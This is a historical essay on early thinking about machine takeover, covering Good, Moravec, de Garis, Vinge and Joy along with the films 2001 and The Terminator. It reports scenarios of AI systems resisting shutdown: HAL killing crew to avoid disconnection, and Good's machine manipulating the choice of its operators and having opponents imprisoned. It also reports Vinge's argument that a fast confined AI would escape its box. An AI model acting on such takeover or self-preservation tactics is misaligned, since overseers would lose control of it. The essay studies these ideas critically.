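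No such machine arrived by either date. One miss does not refute a forecast that an event is only somewhat more likely than not, but it counts against the reasoning behind the forecast. Good had estimated the cost of his 1978 machine by counting the brain's parts, about 10 billion neurons in the cortex with perhaps a hundred branches each. He expected electronic components to be about a million times faster than a neuron. His estimate treated intelligence mainly as a matter of having enough fast hardware. In 2010, Chalmers thought the history of AI showed that software was the bigger obstacle, because nobody had yet found the right algorithms.

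Good's partial answer was to train the machine instead of writing down everything it should do. He compared this to bringing up a baby, first by demonstration and positive and negative reinforcement, then by talk. He also argued that the machine would need to be "ultraparallel", with many parts working at the same time, as in the brain. His guess about the method proved much more accurate than the date he predicted, since artificial neural networks were in wide commercial use by the time Barrat wrote.

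### Whether it was a warning

The paper begins: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." By itself, this sentence is an appeal to hurry. Barrat takes it to mean that the problems of the time, such as the nuclear arms race, had become too hard for people to solve unaided. He suggests that Good, who had seen computing machines help to win one war, hoped machines would come to the rescue again. Good later said that he wrote the sentence during the Cold War, which supports this reading. But Barrat's list of background events includes the assassination of President Kennedy in November 1963, seven months after Good had finished his draft.

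Good's condition that the machine be docile was a brief warning of sorts. He thought it curious that people outside science fiction so seldom made the point. Writers who quote his paragraph have often stopped just before the condition, as Chalmers does, and also omitted the paper's opening sentence. Barrat observes that the omitted passages contain two of the paper's most important ideas. Without them, a reader cannot tell that Good both wanted the machine built soon and saw that it might be hard to control.

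Good's condition relies on the machine to tell people how to control it, rather than on people to work this out themselves. They could trust its advice only if it were already docile, and by then they would have solved most of the problem. Its builders would therefore have to make it docile first, and Good does not explain in the paper how they would do so. Wiener had at least argued in his 1960 article that intelligence and obedience conflict.

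Good had been blunter in his 1959 lecture for IBM. He wrote that the explosion could lead to a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In the 1965 paper, which was more hopeful and became the famous version, he wrote that people would fear and respect the machines, "and perhaps even" love them.

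Good wrote more about control in 1970, in "Some future social repercussions of computers", which lukeprog quotes. In 1951 Turing had thought that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power, but would still feel "greatly humbled" as a species. Wilks (2019) sets this passage beside Good's paper in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*. Good doubted that turning off the power would work. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid and choose older men who did not worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people should keep an eye on the machines' motivation, "just as we should with politicians".

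This is much closer to a modern warning, because the machine gets its way through advice and appointments and uses force only at the end. This also assumes that people have given the machine a say in who runs it. They could refuse, though they would give something up if the machine's other advice was good.

Good hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980, and said that somebody should start an association to consider them. According to his curriculum vitae, he had already helped to start a body for artificial intelligence and the simulation of behaviour, as a member of its founding steering committee in 1965. In the staged account, advocacy groups follow lone thinkers like Good, but his 1970 proposal does not seem to have led to a group at the time.

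In the same paper, Good considered some outcomes worse than human extinction. He wrote that if people died out and the machines were not conscious, the machines' society would continue in complex and interesting ways with nobody there to be interested. He gave this "zombie world" a value of zero, which he thought better than the negative value of many human societies in which a few had lived in luxury and most in misery. This suggests that he was not trying to frighten the public.

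### From survival to extinction

In 1998 Good, then in his eighties, received the Computer Pioneer Award from the IEEE Computer Society. He submitted a short autobiography, written playfully in the third person. Barrat reports that it recalled the opening sentence of the 1965 paper and said that Good "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". It added that he thought "we are lemmings" and that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

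The evidence for Good's change of mind is a single unpublished document, which Barrat quotes directly. Good's longtime assistant and friend, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a copy after Good's death in 2009. Nobody had read it aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat thinks that probably only Pendleton knew it existed. The society's online profile and Good's 2004 curriculum vitae do not include the remark, but one would not expect them to. Barrat himself believed that the intelligence explosion would end badly, but there is no particular reason to doubt his account.

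Barrat calls the change in Good's view a U-turn, which is too strong, because Good had already mentioned extermination in 1959 and described a machine takeover in 1970. His view of rivalry between countries changed more. In 1962 he joked that if America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to merge. He called this "a possible route to world government" and wanted the United Nations to control the result. By 1998 he despaired because of rivalry between countries.

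Other writers had reached that conclusion much earlier. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers, and one of the machines takes control of the planet. In the same year, a writer named Cade argued that countries would have to hand national decisions to machines or be dominated by those that had. Jones and Cade published their versions, but Good's remark became public only with Barrat's book in 2013, so it cannot have influenced what people thought at the turn of the century.

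He also repeated a line from the introduction to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, that man will probably construct "the deus ex machina in his own image". In 1965 this was mostly an engineering guess that the first such machine would resemble a brain. Repeated next to a sentence about lemmings, it reads as a reason for worry.

### Readers before 1990

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that Good was an eminent academic but that his article was "largely unappreciated at the time". He said most later discussion took place outside universities, in popular books, internet forums and workshops, and suggested that the idea's speculative nature had put academics off.

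This is consistent with lukeprog's timeline, which lists only one writer besides Good who clearly borrowed from the paper between 1965 and 1990. In "The Ignorance Explosion" (1974), Julius Lukasiewicz wrote that the survival of man "may depend" on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, but immediately added that the machine might instead take over and make the human race redundant. Lukasiewicz had thus added a warning to Good's opening sentence a quarter of a century before Good revised it himself.

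The timeline lists only arguments its compiler thought new, so it would leave out anyone who merely repeated Good. Quite a few computer scientists could have read the paper without mentioning it in print. Still, there is little sign that it reached journalists or the public, even indirectly, in those years. Vinge quoted the famous paragraph in 1993, and much of its later reputation dates from then. lukeprog himself concluded that these ideas did not come from a few great men but changed as they passed "from mind to mind over the course of many decades".

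### *Summa Technologiae* and *2001*

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem published *Summa Technologiae*, a long non-fiction book about the future of technology, in 1964. He discussed an "intelligence amplifier", a term he took from the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby. It would multiply a person's power of thought as an engine multiplies physical strength. Lem saw a need for it because science was growing exponentially. If the number of scientists had to keep growing at the same rate, everybody would eventually have to be one.

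He did not think that anyone would need to understand such a machine in order to use it, since people use their own brains without understanding them. But he saw the danger of letting a machine of this kind govern a society. People could follow its decisions without being able to follow its reasons, and might learn too late that a policy was bad. This is nearer to Wiener's worry about machines too fast to supervise than to the robots' revolt in *R.U.R.*

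Lem and Good worked on similar questions at nearly the same time, in different languages and apparently without knowing of each other. This weakens the idea that awareness began with one thinker and spread outwards. The usual history also depends heavily on language. A complete English translation of *Summa Technologiae* did not appear until 2013, so English-speaking writers looking for pioneers found Good first.

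Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) reached far more people than either work. On the way to Jupiter, the ship's computer, HAL, wrongly reports a fault, and two astronauts discuss disconnecting HAL. It learns of the plan by reading their lips, then kills one of them outside the ship and cuts off life support to three others in hibernation. The surviving astronaut, Dave Bowman, gets back inside and removes HAL's memory units one by one while it pleads with him to stop.

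Good advised on the film, though there is little evidence of what he contributed. Banks printed a photograph of him with Fred Ordway, one of the film's technical advisers, at the studio in Borehamwood during production. In the novel that Arthur C. Clarke wrote alongside the film, Good and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky show in the 1980s how neural networks could generate themselves, so that people could grow artificial brains much as a human brain develops. The IEEE Computer Society quotes the passage in *Irving John (Jack) Good*. Good later wished that Clarke had chosen the 1990s.

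Clarke drew on the part of Good's work that most later readers skip. His account of HAL's origin is about growing neural networks, which took up most of the 1965 paper, and does not involve an intelligence explosion. HAL does not design a better version of itself, and it is not ultraintelligent in Good's sense, since one man, Bowman, can switch it off once he reaches its memory. In 1970, two years after film audiences watched Bowman do this, Good wrote that switching the machine off was "not as simple as that".

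## Hans Moravec and Hugo de Garis in the 1980s

Hans Moravec began working out when machines would match people because his computer was too slow. As a graduate student at Stanford in the 1970s, he was trying to make a vehicle with a television camera steer around obstacles. The program needed several minutes for each picture, so he often waited hours to learn whether a change had helped. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay in the science-fiction magazine *Analog*, Moravec (1978) concluded that the machines in AI laboratories were up to a million times too slow to match people at what they do most naturally, such as seeing.

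This view was unusual. Moravec's adviser was John McCarthy, who had named the field of artificial intelligence. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough but the field lacked theory, and that McCarthy joked it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Moravec estimated the gap between computers and the human brain in two ways, from vision and from a count of neurons. He reckoned that the human visual system performs 10,000 simple operations a second, such as finding edges, each on a picture of a million points. The PDP-10, the standard laboratory computer, needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was at least 1.6 million times too slow. For the second estimate, he assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch a thousand times a second. That gives 40 trillion bits a second, compared with about 8.5 million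 for the PDP-10. He put the ratio at about a million, though his figures give nearly five million.

A small computer not much weaker than a PDP-10 cost about $1,000, so a million of them would have cost $1 billion. Moravec expected the cost of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, which would bring the price down to $1 million. He therefore predicted machines as capable as people around 1988, and pocket calculators as capable as people 15 years after that, but both dates were far too early.

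A second essay copyrighted the same year, *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978), compared technology with evolution. Moravec noted that evolution took roughly 300 million years to get from the first neuron to worms, another 300 million to reach simple vertebrates, and another 300 million to reach humans. He described technology as moving in 30-year steps, with electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and what he called semi-intelligent machines by 1980. Another 30 years gave "truly smart machines by 2010". The analogy does not explain why the last step should take as long as the others.

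### From the retina to the brain

By the mid-1980s Moravec had decided to make the case more rigorously in a book, *Mind Children*, which Harvard University Press published in October 1988. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an essay adapted from the book, gives the full calculation.

Moravec began with the retina, the thin network of cells at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it better than any other major part of the nervous system. A million fibres leave it, and each carries a signal about a small patch of the image about ten times a second. A computer-vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such signal. The retina therefore does the work of a billion instructions a second (1,000,000 × 10 × 100).

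The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, since retinal neurons are unusually small. As a compromise, Moravec multiplied his estimate of the retina's computing power by 10,000, which gave 10 trillion instructions a second for the brain. This was 10,000 times the power of the Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer of the day, and about a million times that of a desktop computer.

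Moravec had also plotted the cost of calculation since 1900 and found that it fell a thousandfold every 20 years, or halved about every two years. At that rate, the millionfold improvement a personal computer needed to match the brain would take 40 years, until about 2028. He expected a supercomputer to match it in "a little over twenty years", but by his own figures the ten-thousandfold improvement this required would take nearly 27 years at a constant price.

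The weakest step is extrapolating from the retina to the rest of the brain, which may work quite differently. But computing costs were falling so fast that if the brain needed ten times as much computing as Moravec thought, the machine would be delayed by less than seven years. In the 1990s he raised his estimate tenfold, to 100 trillion, by scaling from the retina by volume alone. His date for a personal computer to match the brain stayed at about 2030, because prices had started to fall faster.

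The calculation gives a date for a fast enough machine, but it does not establish whether anyone will know how to program it. Moravec argued in 1978 that evolution had produced fairly high intelligence several times, in octopuses, birds and mammals, so intelligence could not be very hard to design. He compared AI to early aviation, where engineers with weak engines struggled over the finer points of wings. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. He expected faster computers to let researchers test ideas that ran too slowly on existing ones.

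### The dates and what happened

The hardware arrived earlier than Moravec had predicted. He wrote in 2004 that several supercomputers had already passed 10 trillion operations a second. That year Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that also passed that speed and cost about $6 million. By the early 2020s a graphics card for a home computer could do as many simple calculations a second for under $1,000, although it is less flexible than the general-purpose computer he had in mind.

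Robots developed more slowly than Moravec predicted. In *After Life* he expected factories to have general-purpose robots by about 2000. By 2020 robots would be able to imagine the results of an action before trying it, and by 2030 they would have intellects comparable to ours. Five years later, in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) moved the first general-purpose robots to 2000–2010 and robots with human abilities to 2030–2040. In 2004 he described self-steering vehicles whose computers ran about a billion operations a second, which he rated as "about the brainpower of a guppy".

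Moravec could fairly reply that researchers did not have the machines he was counting. The computers available for robotics stayed at about a million instructions a second until 1990, and the supercomputers of 2004 were used for other work. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI tends to improve as fast as its researchers get faster hardware. His argument has held up well, since the neural networks behind recent AI became practical largely because of cheap graphics cards.

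Moravec was less successful in choosing a method. In 1989 he thought neural networks worked best for the simple kind of learning that slugs do, and he expected the fastest progress to come from robots that see and move. But neural networks trained on text were writing essays and computer programs before robots could reliably clear a table. Moravec had given a good reason why this might happen. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and people do it badly, so reasoning should be easier for machines to match.

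### Humanity's heirs

In 1978 Moravec wrote that humans "will simply be outclassed", however benevolent people make the machines. He reasoned that machines would be cheaper to produce and maintain than people, could work in space without air or gravity, and could redesign themselves. Communities with more machines and fewer people would grow faster, and their human members would become a "parasitic drag". He thought the ratio of people to machines would eventually approach zero, and that a descendant "of our culture, but not our genes" would inherit the universe.

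This is close to Samuel Butler's argument of 1872, in which buyers bring about the succession without wanting it. Butler sounded uneasy about it, at least sometimes, but Moravec asked why people should not be happy. He wrote that everybody dies anyway and lives on only through children and culture. He called holding the machines back "an almost certain recipe for long term suicide", because sooner or later a virus, an asteroid or a visitor from the stars would destroy a civilisation that had stayed weak.

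That argument supports building capable machines, but it does not show that people have to disappear. A human society with obedient machines could also deflect an asteroid. Moravec would presumably answer that such a society would lose out to one with fewer humans. If so, people may have no choice about disappearing, but they would still need a reason to be glad about it. Moravec's reason was that culture matters more than the species that carries it.

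He also offered individuals a way to take part. In *After Life* a robot surgeon scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the program. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the tissue and goes on to the next layer, until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer. Moravec meant this for people who would be disappointed to live a very long time and be "grandly upstaged" by machines.

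By 1994 Moravec was writing about safety, and he was still optimistic. He expected taxes on robot companies to pay for the "long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race". Only people would vote, and engineers would build robots that enjoyed serving and had laws like Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics built into them. He accepted that an accident or human malice might produce a rogue machine "with superhuman intelligence and unpleasant goals", but he thought good regulation would deal with the danger. He expected law-abiding companies to suppress such a machine, by force if necessary. He held much the same view in his book *Robot* (1999).

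"Early warning" is therefore a poor description of Moravec's work. According to the publisher's description of *Mind Children*, reproduced on the book's LibraryThing page, Moravec invites readers to speculate about a "plausible, wonderful postbiological future" rather than "warning us of takeover by robots".

### How reviewers received *Mind Children*

*Book Reviews of Mind Children*, a list on Moravec's website, includes reviews in *The Washington Post* on 23 October 1988, *The New York Times* on 1 January 1989 and *The New Yorker* on 9 January. These publications reviewed the book with no sign that an advocacy group had brought it to their attention, although the staged account places the mass media last.

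The poet and novelist Brad Leithauser (1989) reviewed Moravec's book in *The New Yorker* and called it a "tonic book". The review's title, *No Loyalty to DNA*, comes from a remark by Moravec. Leithauser complained that Moravec had neglected the "darker psychological and moral implications" of his ideas. He noticed that Moravec first put quotation marks around a robot's "pain" and then dropped them, as if nobody disputed that a machine could feel. Leithauser also suspected that mortality shapes human life so thoroughly that an immortal being would not be human, so that when man makes himself immortal "he makes himself extinct". He thought humanity might vanish because everybody had accepted Moravec's offer of immortality, not because robots were hostile.

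The mathematician Roger Penrose disputed the premise that all thinking is computation. In *Matter Over Mind*, a review for The New York Review of Books, Penrose (1990) wrote that anyone who accepts this premise seems compelled to accept that computers will equal people and then quickly surpass them, and that humanity will have to surrender its superiority. He thought people were being browbeaten into accepting the premise. But Moravec's argument about cost requires only that machines do the work better and more cheaply, which they might do even if human thought involves something more than computation.

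McCarthy had read the manuscript for Harvard University Press in December 1986. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he recommended publication because many readers would find the ideas interesting. He found the projections of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate" and wanted the book to be "more frank about its wishful thinking". McCarthy was a leading AI researcher, and he treated a book that predicted the end of human dominance as entertaining futurism. His nine numbered criticisms include missing references and the spelling of von Neumann's name, but none concerns the replacement of the human race. The editor may not have wanted his views on that subject, however, and one report does not show what the whole field thought.

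Mediamatic, a Dutch arts magazine, called the book "a giddy assortment of near crackpot ideas" but noted that the publisher had reprinted it four times.

### Apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, later argued in two essays and a 2010 book that writing like Moravec's, which he calls "Apocalyptic AI", was religious. In his view, Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who popularised Moravec's ideas, took the structure of their story from Jewish and Christian apocalypses such as the Book of Revelation. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarises his argument.

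Geraci finds the same four elements in Christian apocalyptic writing and in predictions about AI. The world is divided into mind and body, or software and hardware in the AI version. The writer feels alienated, because brains learn slowly and bodies die. A glorious new world will end this alienation, and people will enter it in a transformed state, which in the AI version means uploading their minds to machines. He also sees two stages in each story. In the Christian one, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the New Jerusalem, and in the AI one, technology produces an earthly paradise before machines replace biological life.

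In the prologue to *Mind Children*, which Leithauser quotes, Moravec calls people "uncomfortable halfbreeds, part biology, part culture" and imagines thought freed from "bondage to a mortal body". He also describes raising the dead by simulating the past in such detail that its inhabitants live again. Rasmus, another reviewer, quotes Moravec as saying that the words "postbiological or even supernatural" best describe the coming future.

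Resemblance to a religious text does not make a forecast wrong. Virginia Tech's machine passed 10 trillion operations a second whatever Moravec's motives were, and anyone who doubts his estimate of the brain's computing power has to argue about neurons. Stories in which a flawed present gives way to a better future are also very common, so a shared outline is only modest evidence that he borrowed from religion. Moravec published his calculations and changed his dates when he had new data, such as transistor prices, which is seldom why religious movements change theirs.

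This reply defends Moravec's forecast but not his enthusiasm for it, which is the part of his work that Geraci's reading explains best. Trends in computer prices cannot show that people should welcome their successors. According to Geraci and Robinson, the critic Syed Mustafa Ali has a different objection, that Geraci's analysis leaves out the history and politics of race and colonialism.

An apocalypse is strictly a revelation, and the kind Geraci has in mind ends happily for the saved. In everyday English the word means the end of the world, a possibility Hugo de Garis was writing about within a year of *Mind Children*.

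### De Garis's two articles of 1989

*AI Magazine*, published by the main American association of AI researchers, put de Garis's first article on its cover in the summer of 1989. He wrote a companion piece for philosophers in May 1989, and the *Revue Internationale de Philosophie* published it in 1990. Both articles centered on his question about the dominant species.

De Garis's timetable was similar to Moravec's. In *AI Magazine*, he predicted that within a generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has real ones, and that researchers would need another generation to learn how to use them. The two men disagreed about whether anyone could keep such machines friendly.

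De Garis (1990), in *The 21st. Century Artilect*, argued that people could not be sure an advanced machine would keep whatever sympathy for them its builders had given it. The machine would improve itself by experimenting on parts of its own structure and keeping the changes that worked, so it would need a standard for judging them. At the top of any such system, there must be some structures that no higher structure judges. If the machine experimented on those as well, de Garis thought the only standard left might be survival, as in evolution. Its sympathy for people could then disappear by chance, and during a shortage of materials it might decide to remove the "hungriest" of the inferior species.

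De Garis rejected Asimov's laws, on which Moravec would later rely, because such laws do not help if the machine makes random changes to whatever enforces them. The argument is sound for a machine that does this, but de Garis does not show that anyone would build one, or that a machine with a purpose would risk that purpose by changing itself at random. He accepted that some intelligent machines would stay obedient, but he did not call them artilects. He wrote that an artilect is "by definition" beyond our control, so part of his conclusion follows from the definition alone. His case would have been stronger if he had argued that, among many competing machines, the ones that looked after themselves would spread.

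De Garis compared AI researchers with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s. He wrote that very few physicists thought hard about what a nuclear war would be like when scientists first announced that they had split the uranium atom, and he feared that AI researchers were about to repeat the mistake. He thought an artilect could be worse than a bomb in one respect, because a bomb is "totally stupid" and people control it.

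The physicists were worried about a laboratory result, whereas de Garis had only a forecast. The comparison also suggests that foresight may not help. In 1939 Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and their warning helped to start the American programme that built one. De Garis similarly expected military powers to argue that they could not risk stopping work on artilects, in case the other side built smarter "soldier robots".

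De Garis wrote that disquiet was growing among "an increasing number" of AI specialists. He cited his own *AI Magazine* article and an essay by David Waltz of Thinking Machines Corporation, which he dated to 1988 in the published version. To show that specialists were taking the idea of artilects seriously, he also cited a 1974 book by the British AI researcher Donald Michie. He therefore cited only two people besides himself. Other researchers may well have been worried in private, but his references do not show that.

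The subtitle of de Garis's 1989 *Revue* article uses Good's phrase "Ultra Intelligent Machine", but the article's reference list includes neither Good nor Moravec, who precede him in the staged account's line of thinkers. De Garis may have picked up the term from one of the popular books on computers that he does list.

Although the *Revue* article was a warning, it was less one-sided than *Mind Children*. De Garis imagined a worldwide ban on building artilects, then gave the Cosmist case against making it permanent. He had already named the two sides, though he still called the Terrans "Terras". He considered sending the Cosmists to a distant planet to build their machines, but noted that the machines might come back.

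The world conference that the *AI Magazine* article called for seems never to have taken place. De Garis did not mention one in 2001 or 2008, when he described how far the debate had spread, and he probably would have if it had been held.

### *The Terminator*

A very large audience already knew the idea of machine takeover before Moravec's or de Garis's work reached bookshops or the cover of *AI Magazine*. In James Cameron's film *The Terminator*, released in October 1984, a computer network built to run American defences becomes intelligent and decides that all people are a threat. It starts a nuclear war, and its machines hunt the survivors. The film was a hit, and cinema audiences had first seen HAL 16 years earlier.

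Awareness of the danger in the 1980s therefore extended beyond a few thinkers, though only a few people may have believed in it. Moravec and de Garis added arguments, with dates and with reasons that readers could check, but far fewer people had seen these.

The film may also have made their work harder by giving editors and colleagues an easy reason not to take it seriously. De Garis seems to have felt this problem, as he assured readers of the *Revue* that building a true artilect was becoming a real possibility and "not merely a science fiction pipe dream".

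## Press attention from 1993 to 2000: Vinge, Kurzweil and Joy

Before the 1990s, journalists covered machine takeover only occasionally, usually when someone published a book or scientists quarrelled. The first sustained coverage came at the end of that decade, while the transhumanist groups were still small. By then, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, had already put together most of the arguments, which he presented in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute.

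In *Technological Singularity*, slightly revised for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He called this event the Singularity because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would stop working at that point. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might also become so closely connected to computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the brain itself.

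All the routes except the biological one depend on better computers, and Vinge based his date on how steadily computers had improved. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so he gave a range, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

The thirty years in Vinge's forecast ended in March 2023, the month the AI company OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that could write working programs and pass many professional exams. It also made mistakes few adults would make and could not complete a long project on its own. The forecast was therefore wrong, although Vinge's outer limit of 2030 has not passed.

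Vinge's own premises allowed for a later date. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in 10 to 40 years (between 2002 and 2032). Vinge thought self-aware machines would need hardware substantially more powerful than the brain, because writing the software would involve many false starts. If hardware progress followed the slow end of Moravec's range, these machines would arrive after 2030.

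It is hard to judge whether superhuman intelligence has arrived through closer connection between people and computers. Vinge thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test, so by that standard someone could claim it had arrived in 1993.

### A prisoner who thinks faster

Eric Drexler, an engineer who had popularised nanotechnology (building things at the scale of atoms), believed that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge disagreed. He asked readers to imagine that masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did had locked them in a house with limited access to outside data. He had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out over some years of the prisoner's time.

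At a speed ratio of a million to one, a year of the prisoner's thought takes 32 seconds of the masters' time, and ten years take just over five minutes. Besides time to think, the prisoner needs some influence over the people outside, and has it only because they want answers and act on them. If they asked only for things they could check, such as mathematical proofs, escape would be much harder, but they would also lose much of the reason for building the machine.

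Vinge also rejected the idea of building rules into the machine's mind, which Moravec would propose a year later. He argued that rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machine. His argument is doubtful for ordinary customers, who have little use for a machine that ignores them, but more convincing for rival armies, which might accept the risk rather than fall behind.

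Vinge applied the same reasoning to bans. Even if every government were terrified of the Singularity, he wrote, automation's advantages were so great that forbidding it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Good had hoped an ultraintelligent machine would be docile, but Vinge thought it would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought humans might go extinct, and that this might not be the most frightening outcome. Minds much like ours might survive as components of larger machines, some of them doing nothing but processing signals.

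Vinge thought science-fiction writers had felt the problem first, because they kept trying to describe the future in detail and found they could not see past a certain point. He expected people in other creative fields to feel it next, and he gave advocacy groups no role in spreading awareness. Meanwhile, he expected critics of machine intelligence to keep getting good press.

### Warwick, Kurzweil, Moravec and Gershenfeld

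Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England, wrote for a wider audience and was much blunter. His *March of the Machines* (1997) had the subtitle *Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World*. He argued that economic pressure would drive automation and that arms races would push countries to give robotic weapons more autonomy. He also argued that even machines that began with no wish for power might modify themselves, and that those that moved towards a will to survive would be the most likely to resist being turned off.

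In the blurb for Warwick's book, the publisher promised robots with the brain power of cats within five years, which was far too soon. John Durant, reviewing the book in the *New Statesman*, objected to Warwick's suggestion that the chess computer Deep Blue had deliberately let Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match. Durant could not tell how seriously Warwick meant it. Claims like this made the book easy to dismiss, though its argument about survival does not depend on them.

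Three more books appeared within a few months of each other in 1998 and 1999: *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, *Robot* by Moravec, and *When Things Start to Think* by Neil Gershenfeld of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kurzweil and Moravec expected machines to become far more intelligent than people during the 21st century. Gershenfeld wrote mostly about putting computers into everyday objects, which has little to do with AI displacing humans.

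Kurzweil's forecasts rest on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that technological change speeds up exponentially. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) estimated that the rate of progress was doubling about every ten years, so that the 21st century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The total is 20,460 years if the first decade runs at twice the 2000 rate, the second at four times and the tenth at 1,024 times (10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024)). However, while transistors are easy to count, there is no agreed way to measure a year's worth of progress in general.

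In March 1999, the *Los Angeles Times* published *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?*, in which Gary Chapman, who directed a technology project at the University of Texas, discussed the three books. He began with HAL and told readers that future machines might keep people as pets. The books had prompted a symposium at Indiana University on 6 March, "Intelligent Machines: The End of Humanity?", which drew more than 300 spectators.

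Chapman gave most of the second half to objections. He thought the philosopher John Searle had a "devastating" one, that computers follow instructions about symbols while brains work with what the symbols mean. Like Penrose's objection to Moravec, this leaves open whether machines could outcompete people. Rob Kling, who organised the symposium, asked who would build superintelligent machines, since manufacturers wanted robotic arms for specific tasks and had little use for general intelligence. This described the market well in 1999, but no longer did once companies found that a single general-purpose model could do many of the jobs for which they had bought separate programs.

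### "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"

Bill Joy reached more people than any of these authors. He had written an early version of the Unix operating system as a graduate student, co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems and helped develop the programming language Java. In April 2000 *Wired*, a magazine known for its enthusiasm about digital technology, put his warning on its cover. Kurzweil says he helped alert Joy to the dangers.

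Joy thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics shared one new danger, the ability to make more of themselves. He explained this to Walker in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, a conversation for the *Wild Duck Review* in 2000. A bomb does its damage once and a factory has to make the next one, but a flu virus uses each person it infects to make more of itself, so the harm can grow far beyond the original act. Something that doubled every hour would pass a trillion copies in under two days if it did not run out of material.

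Joy feared that genetics could produce a "white plague", an engineered disease that kills selectively. He feared that nanotechnology could produce microscopic devices that spread and destroy, released by accident or on purpose, and that robotics could produce superintelligent machines that compete with people for resources. He thought that once an intelligent robot existed, it would be "only a small step to a robot species".

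Joy considered these technologies worse than nuclear weapons because they need no rare materials or large facilities. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, in a passage that Markoff (2000) quoted in *The New York Times*. He also thought defence would be harder than attack, because someone defending against engineered viruses has to stop every one, including those nobody has seen before. He compared this to having a perfect immune system.

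Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. Scientists would have to adopt strict codes of ethics so that others could verify compliance. But Joy told Markoff he doubted that anybody could rein in commercial development. When a reporter asked how he personally would stop it, he said that Sun had always struggled with being an ethical innovator, then added, "I'm trailing off here."

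The precedent is weaker than it looks because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. Joy was also inconsistent about what he feared. He warned one interviewer of "one crazy person doing something very bad", but told Walker he worried less about a megalomaniac than about a normal business venture with a disastrous result. The inconsistency matters because a code of ethics that might restrain a business would hardly stop a madman.

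Self-replication also connects robots only loosely to the other two dangers. A virus needs a host to copy itself, but a robot would need mines, factories and electricity, and people could block access to these unless the robots outwitted them. The danger from robots therefore comes mainly from their intelligence, and Joy added little to what Kurzweil and Moravec had already written about that.

### March 2000

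The coverage began before the magazine was on sale. On Sunday 12 March, *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction* (Garreau, 2000) reported in *The Washington Post* that Joy meant his warning to recall Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt. Markoff's report followed on Monday. Both reporters had interviewed Joy by telephone.

The news agency Reuters opened its story with a nightmare world in which "supersmart machines force mankind into extinction". *The Globe and Mail*'s *Technology close to being out of control, respected Silicon Valley figure writes* (2000) began almost identically on 14 March, so the two would be counted as separate newspaper articles despite containing little more than one piece of reporting. Reuters put the robots first, although Garreau found that it was self-replicating plagues that deeply worried Joy. On 17 March The Register (2000), a British technology news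 site, called Joy's essay a landmark and complained that sensationalists had pounced on its quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with parcel bombs. Joy condemned the bombings but saw "some merit" in Kaczynski's reasoning about technology.

Joy's standing explains much of this attention. Kurzweil said that the warnings were not entirely new and compared them to the financier George Soros criticising capitalism. Markoff similarly said that such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. He named Kurzweil, Moravec and the historian George Dyson as recent writers on superintelligent machines but did not mention Vinge. In *Joy, to the World*, the critic Virginia Postrel instead attributed the attention to *Wired*'s "genius for publicity" and called Joy a techno-celebrity.

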